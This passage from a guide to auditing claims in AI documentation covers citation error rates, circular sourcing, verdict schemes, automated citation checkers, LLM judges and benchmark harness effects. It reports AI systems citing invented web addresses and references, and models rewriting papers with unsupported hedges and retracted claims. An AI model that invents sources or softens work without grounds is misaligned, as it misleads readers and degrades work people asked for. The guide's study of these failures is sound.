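Writers also make these mistakes without AI. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of about 32,000 citations in medical papers against their sources. They estimated that 16.9% of citations misstated the source and that 8.0% did so seriously. In an example from one early study, authors made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

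Baethge and Jergas found that error rates had not improved over four decades and were only slightly lower in more influential journals. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

Wakeling and colleagues reached a similar figure by sending researchers a real citation of their own work and asking whether it was appropriate. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% said it was not, with no significant difference between disciplines. Only about 2% of those invited took part, probably because spam filters caught many of the emails, and researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020), an older and smaller study, checked 250 random citations in leading general science journals and found an error rate of 25%.

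The citation error rate depends heavily on how strict the judge is. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 62.4% of respondents said their article fully supported the statement citing it, 29.5% said it did so partly, 6.5% called it unrelated and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. Counting anything less than full support as an error would raise the rate from 16.6% to 37.6%. Of the respondents who thought the citing author had oversimplified their work, 43.7% still considered the citation appropriate.

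Reviewers of AI documentation would recognize some of their complaints. One respondent had described a strong correlation, which the citing authors presented as causation. Another had reported a result that held only in young subjects, and the citing authors left out the age restriction. A third suspected that the citing authors had read only the title, which happened to contain the word "transporter".

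These figures come from academic papers, mostly in medicine. README files have no peer reviewers or journal editors, so their error rate could well be higher. Even at 16.9%, if errors fell at random, a document with ten citations would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one misstatement. A reviewer therefore has good reason to check every citation behind an important claim, even when the first few are accurate.

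### Independence and circular sourcing

A source is independent if the people behind it neither made the claim nor have a stake in it. Du and colleagues look for shared authors, shared employers and close links between the works that the sources cite. They collected 11 sources on the quantum paper. Four supporting papers came from the company behind the method, and each shared at least four of the original paper's six authors, so they should not be counted as independent confirmations.

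A developer's own test can still be good evidence. Du and colleagues also grade claims by the type of support they have. Physical measurement ranks highest, then simulation and theory, then a citation of someone else's work, and finally a bare assertion. The maintainers' test for claim A ranks near the top of this scale, and claim E is at the bottom. The reviewer notes that only the project's own account supports A and moves on.

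Circular sourcing, where several sources seem to confirm a claim but all depend on the same original source, is harder to spot. Suppose the reviewer searches for more evidence on claim D and finds three news articles reporting that the standards body recommends the filter. Two of the articles cite the third, which relied on a press release from the project. The claim now appears in the README, a press release and three articles, and all of them trace back to the maintainers.

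Scientists and policymakers have repeated for decades that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and uses 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced the citations among 3,693 documents that contained one of these figures or had been cited for it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support offered original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended at a document that gave no data for the number or did not contain it at all. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain that figure.

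The earliest primary source they found for the 40% figure was a forecast that irrigation would need to supply 40% of the world's grain by 2000. Only one document in the network cites this forecast, so it probably did little to spread the claim.

Puy and colleagues also found that writers changed the strength of a figure as they passed it on. In about 9% of citation paths, a hedged figure such as "approximately 70%" became a firm one with no new data. In about 8%, a firm figure became hedged, so the writers seem to have been careless more than eager to exaggerate. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* describes an attempt to trace a common claim about suicide among physicians. Every citation chain ended at an uncited claim, a document that did not contain the claim, or a document the researchers could not open.

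The irrigation figures may still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from the available data, they got ranges of 18% to 50% for crops and 45% to 90% for water, and both famous numbers fall within those ranges. Circular sourcing removes the apparent evidence for a claim but doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

### Checking that the source is still current

A source that supported a claim when it was cited may no longer support it. For example, the maintainers of a filter for harmful requests may have tested version 1.0 but now distribute version 1.4. If they have changed how the filter detects those requests, the old result may be too high or too low for version 1.4. The reviewer reads the release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.4 and records any changes to detection.

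For published research, the reviewer also looks for corrections and retractions. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* cites several studies in biomedicine and psychology that found that authors continue to cite papers approvingly after they are retracted. The original team may also fail to mention the retraction. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* follows a 2012 *Nature* paper on cell death that was retracted in 2014, after several groups reported that they could not reproduce the findings. In September 2015, the website of one of its senior authors still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction.

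Two later papers, by researchers unconnected with either side, suggested that the original finding might be right after all. Reviewers should therefore date each verdict, because later evidence can overturn it whether it supported or rejected the claim.

### The five verdicts

With the tracing done, the reviewer gives each claim one of five verdicts.

- Supported: the reviewer has read evidence that establishes the claim at its stated strength and scope.
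- Overstated: the evidence supports only a weaker or narrower version.
- Contradicted: the evidence shows that the claim is false as written.
- No evidence found: the reviewer looked where evidence would probably be and found nothing that settles the claim either way.
- Cannot be checked: evidence that would settle the claim is out of the reviewer's reach, for example because it is confidential or lost.

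Claim A is overstated. The maintainers' test supports a high blocking rate only for an earlier version on English prompts, and the small sample leaves some uncertainty about the exact figure. Nothing shows that version 1.4 does worse, so "contradicted" would be too strong a label.

Claim B is also overstated, because the maintainers claimed to beat every commercial filter but compared theirs with only two. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. One email without a proper approval contradicts the claim, but the company has to account for every email to support it. Similarly, one commercial filter that did better in a fair test would contradict claim B, but the maintainers would have to test the whole market to support it.

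Claim C is also overstated. An independent firm audited the web server, but a reader will assume that "independently audited" in a filter's README refers to the filter. This verdict is debatable, because a reviewer who had listed the claim as "an independent firm audited the filter" could fairly write "no evidence found". Reviewers should therefore record how they read the claim next to the verdict.

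The verdict for claim D is "no evidence found". The cited page doesn't mention the filter, and the news articles trace back to the project. The standards body may have recommended the filter elsewhere. If the body told the reviewer that it never recommends products, the verdict would change to "contradicted".

The reviewer also marks Claim E "no evidence found", because it cites nothing and a search of the repository found no tests involving children or requests that children might make. Zhao would ask for a more precise claim before checking any records, because a claim such as "our agent is safe" does not specify what would count as evidence. That is the better course when the maintainers answer their messages. When they don't, the reviewer can look for evidence of the least demanding reasonable reading, which here is that somebody has tested the filter with children in mind.

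A common mistake is to treat a missing source as proof that a claim is false. In Zhao's example, the company's server should hold a record of each approval. If the log is complete and one approval is missing, the claim is false. If the company has lost part of the log, the approval may never have been given or its record may have been lost, so the verdict for that email has to stay open.

A claim with weak support may still be true, and auditors of AI claims often say so. Auditors called none of the 17 claims about compressed models false, and they thought several were very probably correct despite weak evidence. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) goes further and rules out the label "refuted". It tests whether a model's published lead could come from chance and from its developer picking the best of several versions. Even when the answer is yes,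 the audit does not conclude that the developer did this. A missing citation doesn't show that a claim is false, and Baethge and Jergas note that a misquoted source doesn't automatically invalidate one either.

Other researchers use different scales. Zhao has three verdicts and calls the open cases "undecidable", while He and colleagues sort citations into six categories and, when several apply, choose the most serious. If a claim exceeds its source in scope or strength but the source clearly supports part of it, they class it as a minor error. That rule may suit academic papers, but it would be too lenient for claim A, because the difference between versions 1.0 and 1.4 could affect whether children see harmful material.

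### What to record

A second reviewer should be able to repeat the check without asking the first. The record for claim D might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | README for version 1.4, copy saved 2 November 2026, with repository identifier |
| Exact words | "Recommended by a national standards body" |
| Reading | The body has publicly advised people to use this filter. |
| Kind and rank | Process claim, fourth of five |
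| Cited source | The body's page of advice on choosing filters, with its address, date and a saved copy |
| What the source contains | General advice. The body names no product anywhere on the page. |
| Further search | On 3 November the reviewer searched the body's website and recent news for the filter's name and found three articles, all traceable to the project's press release. |
| Verdict | No evidence found |
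| What would change it | A statement from the body about the filter |

The search entry matters most when the verdict is "no evidence found", because that verdict means little unless readers know where the reviewer looked. A second reviewer may think of a better place to look. For claims with a source, the record should also give the page or section of the passage that decided the verdict.

In a published audit, readers also need to know which checks they can repeat. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) lists each original claim with its status, the decisive evidence and what the public can verify. One claim was that an AI system reduced hallucinations, meaning invented findings in its reports. The auditors marked it as withdrawn because the researchers had measured how often the reports disagreed with existing labels but had never compared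 the reports with the images. When a developer has withheld evidence, Samadi advises recording what it withheld and the reason it gave. Samadi also gives separate scores for how clearly a developer documents a claim and how much confidence the evidence deserves, because a developer can present confidential evidence in a very orderly way.

Even careful reviewers disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas combined reported agreement between raters, with an average kappa of 0.73, and the three experts who labelled citations for He and colleagues reached about 0.75. Those are good scores, but they still allow for a fair number of disagreements.

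For the claims that matter most, a second reviewer should therefore work from the same saved copies and the same list without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. The audit of the compressed models used two separate AI sessions in a similar way, and people settled every disagreement. The auditors warned that the sessions were not fully independent because both relied on the same kind of model. Two maintainers of the same project would not be fully independent either, so the second reviewer should come from outside it.

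## Checking claims with software and language models

A reviewer can check one README by hand in an afternoon, but checking thousands of model cards that way would take too long, so software can take over part of the work. An automated checker usually works in the same order as a careful person. It extracts the claims, finds the source for each one, confirms that the source exists and matches the reference, retrieves the relevant passage, checks whether it supports the claim, and passes doubtful cases to a person.

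Most tools handle only one or two of these stages. They are best at looking things up and worst at judging how well evidence supports a claim. Researchers have tested them mainly on academic papers, reference lists and answers from AI search tools, so their accuracy on model cards and READMEs could be quite different.

### Extracting the claims

Language models are good at picking out sentences that contain claims. To measure overstatement in research papers, James and colleagues had eight models vote on which sentences in the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers were claims, and collected 10,641. When they checked 200 random sentences by hand, the vote was right for more than 98% of them.

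A tool that works sentence by sentence, though, would give a single verdict on claims joined in one sentence, such as the blocking rate and the comparison with commercial filters in the invented chatbot filter's README. Extracting a claim can also separate it from the words that explain it. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) kept the text around each claim so that a later stage could tell, for example, that "it" meant a particular treatment.

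They also dropped every claim shorter than 60 characters and every claim that cited more than one source. These rules make sense for a large study, but the first would remove "Safe for children", the most important claim in the README. A reviewer should therefore check the extracted list against the document before going further, which takes a few minutes.

### Checking that the source exists

Link checking is the simplest stage. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) released a small tool for it, urlhealth, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The tool requests each web address and labels it live if the page loads. If the server reports that the page doesn't exist, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed but is now gone. If there is no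 copy, the tool labels the address as probably invented. It labels all other cases "unknown", such as sites that block automated visitors.

AI systems often fail this test when they cite sources of their own. Rao and colleagues checked the addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. A "deep research" version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cited about 113 addresses per question, did worst. In a second test, 4.0% of the addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on mathematics did not open, compared with 17.4% on healthcare and medicine. The web archive used to judge whether an address had ever existed is incomplete, so some of the addresses counted as invented may belong to real pages that were never saved.

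Letting a model check its own addresses can fix most of these failures. When Rao and colleagues let three models run urlhealth on their own answers, the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%, but either figure is a large improvement. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds.

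Between 10% and 20% of the addresses stayed in the "unknown" group. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% were live, or blocked but accessible. A reviewer should open such links by hand rather than count them as broken.

A working link is also weak evidence that a source supports a claim. The urlhealth tool would accept the README's link to the standards body's page, even though that page never mentions the filter.

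### Matching the reference

Many documents cite papers by author, title and year, so a checker has to find the paper and compare the details. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) searches several databases of published research, and then the web, for the closest match. A language model scores how well the reference fits the record on a scale from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the score to label the reference as exact, a minor error or a major error.

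To test it, they took 982 genuine physics references, had a language model introduce small errors into 300 of them, and had it rewrite another 326 as references to papers that don't exist. The tool correctly labeled 88.9% of the 792 references they had set aside for the test. It caught almost all the invented papers and did worst on small errors, because an unusual way of writing an author's name can look much like a wrong name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70.1% of the references from memory and 81.6% when it could search the web.

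Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than errors people make. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on both in *CiteAudit*. Their artificial set had 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 altered ones. Their real set had 2,889 genuine references and 467 with naturally occurring errors, ranging from a wrong author to a paper that doesn't exist.

| Checker | Genuine references wrongly flagged, artificial set | Genuine references wrongly flagged, real set | Faulty references caught, real set |
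|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 75% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 17% | 47% | 72% |
| CiteAudit | 4% | 5% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references in the artificial set but almost half of them in the real one. Shi and colleagues present the two sets as closely matched because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in each. But that comparison covered only faulty references, and GPTZero's false-positive rate rose from 17% on the artificial set to 47% on the real one. A buyer should ask a vendor for the false-positive rate on real documents.

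CiteAudit did best by a wide margin, but Shi and colleagues built both the tool and the test. This is the same conflict of interest that makes developers' own benchmark results worth checking. Newer general-purpose models would probably do better than the ones in the table.

### Finding the right passage

Software and language models can check a claim only against sources they can open. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Without a library login, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42 of them and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15. With a university login, they found 82 and 79. Besides paywalls, one scientific society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests even though most of the articles were free to read, and some older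 articles exist online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot read.

A checker that cannot open a source may report that it found no evidence, when it should report that the claim cannot be checked without access. The tool should therefore record every source it failed to open.

Once the checker has the source, it has to find the passages that bear on the claim. James and colleagues trained search models to do this within a paper. The first 20 results from the best model contained 48% of the passages that their annotating models had marked as relevant. Each claim had many such passages, so a short list can't be expected to contain them all, but the missing ones may state the conditions under which the claim holds.

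In the README's test log, for instance, the headline figure comes before the tested version and the language of the prompts. A checker that retrieves only the first line will find that the figure matches the README exactly and mark the claim as supported.

Tools can still misjudge a source when they have its full text. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked how important the Spanish plume was in each. All three correctly identified the 18 articles in which it mattered, but they also wrongly included between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing. A checker that made the same error would treat a source that mentions a product once as if it had evaluated the product.

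Evidence in pictures is easy to miss too. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello checked claims against the transcripts and descriptions of videos, then rechecked 997 of them with the video itself. About 125 more claims counted as supported, roughly a quarter of those the text-only check had rejected. Developers often publish test results as charts, so a checker that reads only the text of a system card could also reject well-supported claims.

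### Judging whether the passage supports the claim

For this stage, researchers usually give a language model the claim and the evidence and ask for a verdict. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used three such models as judges to audit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can answer questions with claims that cite YouTube videos. They asked it roughly 2,100 questions on medicine, economics and general knowledge and collected 11,943 pairs of a claim and a video.

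Depending on the subject, GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims as unsupported, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 3.7% to 6.5%. Most of GPT-5.2's rejections were for overstatement. The other two mostly rejected claims with precise details, such as a date or a name, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. For all three judges, few of the rejected claims contradicted the evidence outright. An invented detail makes a claim sound better researched, and few viewers will search an hour of video to check it.

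Earlier audits of text-based systems found many more citation problems. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello cite a 2023 study in which AI search engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, and a 2025 study in which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. These audits covered different systems and applied different standards, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from better models.

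Two human annotators each labelled about 100 claims, and the judges agreed with them on 80% to 95%. The second annotator's sample included about 50 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had passed, and the annotator agreed with every one of those verdicts. A sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Gemini 3 Flash passed more than 11,000 claims in the full audit, so it could have missed more unsupported claims than it flagged.

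A language model judge can do far worse when the evidence is more technical. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had a model judge 482 claims from computer science papers against a summary of each paper's methods and results. Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims from the same material. Both students agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. The sample is small, but Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the judge's labels after that.

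Liao and colleagues told the judge that an author's restatement of a claim is not evidence for it. A paper's conclusion often repeats the claim in its abstract, and a checker that searches for matching text will find the repetition first. People also mistake such repetition for evidence. A tool that checks system cards needs the same instruction, because developers often make a claim in the summary and repeat it in the results section. The instruction is not enough by itself, since the judge still did badly.

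Du and colleagues combine most of the stages in one system, AutoVerifier, which they used to examine a paper on quantum computing. Of the 20 claims the tool extracted, it rated 6 as fully supported, 8 as partly supported and 3 as overclaims. The other 3 were neutral or descriptive. The tool also found a rebuttal in which researchers had replaced the quantum step with a simple non-quantum calculation and got results of similar quality.

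Du and colleagues conclude that structured checking by language models can "reliably evaluate" new technologies. They base this on a single case and did not compare the tool's output with expert judgments, so their conclusion is overstated by the tool's own standards.

### When judges share the same errors

Taking a majority vote among several language models probably reduces errors, but by less than if their mistakes were unrelated, because the models learn from similar text. If three judges each erred on 10% of claims and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be wrong on fewer than 3%. If all three made the same mistakes, the vote would still be wrong on 10%.

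In the video audit, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed more than 96% of the time. In a majority vote, they would have overruled most of GPT-5.2's extra findings of overstatement, whether or not those findings were right. Gemini 3 Flash was also judging the output of another model in its family.

Running the same judge twice is even less informative, because a judge can repeat its mistakes. Liao and colleagues used a model to identify claims that a rewritten paragraph had retracted. A second run of that model agreed closely with the first, with a kappa of 0.87, but the kappa with a different model was only 0.35.

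Disagreement between judges is more useful because it helps the reviewer decide which claims to check. All three judges gave the same verdict on 87.7% of the claims about videos. The remaining 12.3%, about 1,470 claims, would be good candidates for human review.

### Finding overstatement within one document

Some tools check a document's claims against the evidence it contains rather than against outside sources. This suits system cards and risk reports because they usually include the developer's own test results.

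James and colleagues trained models to score claims from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Their best model reached 0.58 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect, up from 0.32 before training. With only a paper's text and not its figures, it reached 0.53. The "correct" scores are averages of scores from language models, so the 0.58 mostly measures agreement with other models. Two human evaluators rated only 30 claims, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at 0.62, which is reasonable but still leaves a lot of disagreement. James and colleagues advise readers to treat a high score as a reason for closer human review.

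Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained a model to list reasons why a paper's main claims might not hold. On average, 47% of its points were both correct and serious, and it identified 51% of the serious concerns already known about each paper. Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, identified 74% of the known concerns, but only 29% of its points were both correct and serious, so a reviewer would have to discard most of them.

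Those percentages depend on the grader, which was also a language model. When Ryu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, the share of known concerns that Opus 5 raised fell from 74% to 54%. Human experts aren't a much more reliable standard. Three of them rated the same 226 criticisms, and their ratings correlated at about 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 correlation between the experts and the automatic grader.

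PaperCritic also did poorly on tasks other than reviewing academic papers. On a code review test, about 8% of its points were good and it found 17% of the known problems. Model cards differ from conference papers at least as much as some of these tasks do, so before using such a tool on model cards, a team should try it on a few dozen claims that people have already checked.

### Asking a model to fix the wording

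After a model flags an overstated claim, a reviewer can ask it for a better version. Liao and colleagues tested how well this works by asking 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. All the papers predated the release of ChatGPT.

The researchers looked for what they call defensive writing, meaning changes that narrow or question the authors' claims without support in the material the model had. The original paragraphs contained 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.94 in GPT-6 Astra's versions. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro added almost no unsupported qualifications. When the researchers asked only for polishing, every model stayed close to the original. When they asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning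 reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many qualifications as it did when the request mentioned peer review.

Some of this caution was warranted. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged the changes GPT-6 Astra had made when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both found all 20 of its changes to overstated or contradicted claims justified, and all 4 of its changes to supported claims unnecessary. In one of those four, the authors' measurements showed that one set of summaries was simpler than another, but GPT-6 Astra had been given only the paragraph, without the measurements, and rewrote the sentence to say that the degree of simplification was not established.

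The added qualifications were less useful. The students judged 60 of them, from three models. They agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were justified and 3 were wrong.

When Liao and colleagues removed only the defensive qualifications from 144 rewritten paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, though part of the drop may come from content lost in the trimming. Four human readers, who each saw only one version of any paragraph, rated the defensive versions harder to read and less certain in tone than the polished ones. A developer who revises a model card to raise its score from an AI reviewer may therefore fill it with caveats that don't help readers make decisions.

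A language model given only the chatbot filter's README might add that "these results do not establish safety in all settings", which is true of any test. The useful qualification is that the maintainers tested version 1.0 on 500 English prompts, but that information is only in the test log.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a document contains 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. It catches 16 unsupported claims and misses 4. It also flags 8 supported claims, so 8 of its 24 flags, or one in three, are wrong.

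Its maker could truthfully advertise that the checker judges 88 of every 100 claims correctly, but a program that approved every claim would judge 80 correctly.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how many of the claims are bad. This table shows results from the same checker on three documents with 100 claims each.

| Unsupported claims | Caught | Missed | Supported claims flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
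|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 53% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 11% |

A larger share of the flags on a careful developer's documents will therefore be false than on a careless one's. CiteAudit has the same problem even though it is much more accurate. About 14% of the references in its real-world test were faulty, and a quarter of its flags were wrong. If only 2% had been faulty, nearly three-quarters of its flags would have been wrong at the same error rates. A reviewer who publishes a list of "fake references" from such a tool without checking it could accuse many honest people.

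The 4 missed claims are harder to deal with because nothing marks them among the 76 that the checker passed. A reviewer who rereads 15 of those 76 at random has only about a 59% chance of finding at least one. If "Safe for children" is one of the 4, the hours that the checker saved do little to make up for missing it.

Some tools let the user adjust how strict the check is. Khajavi and colleagues convert a score into a label using two cut-offs, which the user can move without rerunning the check. With a stricter setting, the checker in the example might catch 19 of the 20 unsupported claims but wrongly flag 24 of the 80 supported ones. The reviewer would then read 43 flags instead of 24 and miss 1 claim instead of 4. The extra reading is worthwhile for safety claims but probably not for a list of minor features.

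### What to leave to software

Software can open links and match references with little supervision. It is faster than a person and doesn't get bored. A person still needs to open the links it could not classify and confirm every flag before telling anyone that a reference is invented. Most flags take a minute or two to confirm.

Software can make a first attempt at extracting claims and finding passages, but a person should correct the results by splitting joined claims and restoring short ones that a filter removed. They should also read the text around the quoted lines, especially any description of the test setup.

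A person should decide whether the source supports any claim on which a reader might base a serious decision, even if the checker passed it. For other claims, a language model's judgment is good enough to decide what to review first. A reviewer can start with the claims on which several models disagree, then take those that all of them flag, and read a random sample of the rest. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found that unsupported claims tended to be longer and to use words that did not appear in the source, which gives the reviewer another easy way to choose what to read first.

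Whoever publishes the results should also state which tool and version produced each verdict, what the tool could not open, and which verdicts a person confirmed. Otherwise readers can't tell how strong the audit's evidence is, which is the same problem as in the documents being audited.

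## Testing claims about what a system can do

A capability claim usually rests on a test score. The score may be accurate even if the claim is overstated, so the reviewer has to check both the score and whether it supports the claim.

### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, divide this check into three steps. The reviewer first decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, can be measured directly, while a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is abstract and can only be inferred. The reviewer then writes out the claim in full, and finally asks what evidence connects the test to it.

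If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that is good evidence that it can also solve textbook algebra, because the problems call for similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, which contest scores barely measure.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Salaudeen and colleagues borrow five kinds of validity from psychological testing. The table applies them to an invented company that advertises that its chatbot "diagnoses patients as well as a doctor". The chatbot answers 90% of the questions in a medical licensing exam correctly.

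| Kind of validity | What the reviewer asks | Possible problem with the company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test items cover everything in the claim? | The exam has few questions on rare childhood diseases. |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with, or predict, a result that people already trust? | Nobody has compared the exam score with the chatbot's diagnoses of real patients. |
| Construct | Does the test measure the quality named in the claim, and only that? | The chatbot could pass by recalling textbooks. |
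| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Exam questions list the relevant symptoms, but patients forget some and mention others that don't matter. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A clinic might replace its night doctor with the chatbot. |

The reviewer doesn't need equally strong evidence on all five for every claim. If the company had claimed only that its chatbot does well on licensing exams, the main questions would be whether the test covered the exam's topics and whether the score holds on new exam questions. If it had claimed that the exam score predicts accurate diagnosis, the reviewer would want a comparison of exam scores with diagnostic accuracy, but wouldn't need to settle what clinical reasoning is. Regulators have challenged some advertised accuracy figures over similar gaps in evidence.

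Claims about constructs, meaning abstract abilities such as reasoning, need the most evidence. To support the claim "our chatbot has clinical reasoning", a company would have to show that the chatbot's exam scores correlate with other tests of reasoning, not just with tests of memory. Developers rarely do this. Claims based on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, are one example. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic has described Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", and Salaudeen and colleagues show a developer presenting GPQA scores as evidence of that ability.

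Salaudeen and colleagues read GPQA as best supporting a narrow claim, that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For a claim about scientific questions in general, a reviewer would also want to know whether GPQA scores predict results on other exams, which GPQA's creators had not tested. A claim about general reasoning would need evidence that separates reasoning from memorised knowledge, which nobody had produced. GPQA's creators compared experts with non-experts who could use Google, but the time limit may have made the questions harder for people for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues relied only on the original GPQA paper for this example, so later research may have filled some of these gaps.

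Applying the framework takes a lot of judgement, because its ratings of evidence are openly subjective and researchers do not agree on how abilities such as reasoning and memory relate in AI systems. It also has no rule for combining the ratings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds such a rule but keeps only content, construct and external validity. A claim with insufficient evidence on any of the three counts as speculative. This standard is sensible for claims that could lead to serious harm, but probably too strict for a list of minor features.

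### The model and its test setup

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the agent uses with the number people need, so 99.9% is not the share of games won. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

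ARC Prize, the nonprofit that owns the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups on games it does not publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in one and 62.7% in the other. The setups differed in their harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model remembers between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations.

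OpenAI had already objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and older messages were summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI said that tests without these settings underrate what customers get, because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use them.

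ARC Prize defends both setups. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures how well a model works with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's products has good reason to prefer the 99.9%, but the 62.7% is a better starting point for comparing companies.

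OpenAI's sentence is therefore overstated in the same way as the scam filter's 92%, because it leaves out a condition that changed the score by 37 points. Adding "with reasoning kept between moves" would correct most of the overstatement.

Astra's score also depended on its reasoning setting. In the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six settings and was higher at "none" than at "low". In the adapter, the six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%. OpenAI quoted the highest, which made little difference here but could matter a lot on a benchmark where results vary more.

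### How the rivals were run

News reports made the omission worse. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra led Sol by 55 points when both used that harness, but by 92 points in the comparison the outlets published.

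TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar memory settings, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result. The two models played different sets of games, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A better harness may also improve competitors' models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5, which had scored 30.16%, reached 99.95% with Strands Agents' own agent software. Strands Agents was testing a product it promotes, and anyone can practise on the benchmark's 25 public games, so a reviewer should find out which games it used. Even so, a developer that tunes the setup for its own model and runs competitors with default settings will usually exaggerate its lead.

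### From 99.9% to "AGI"

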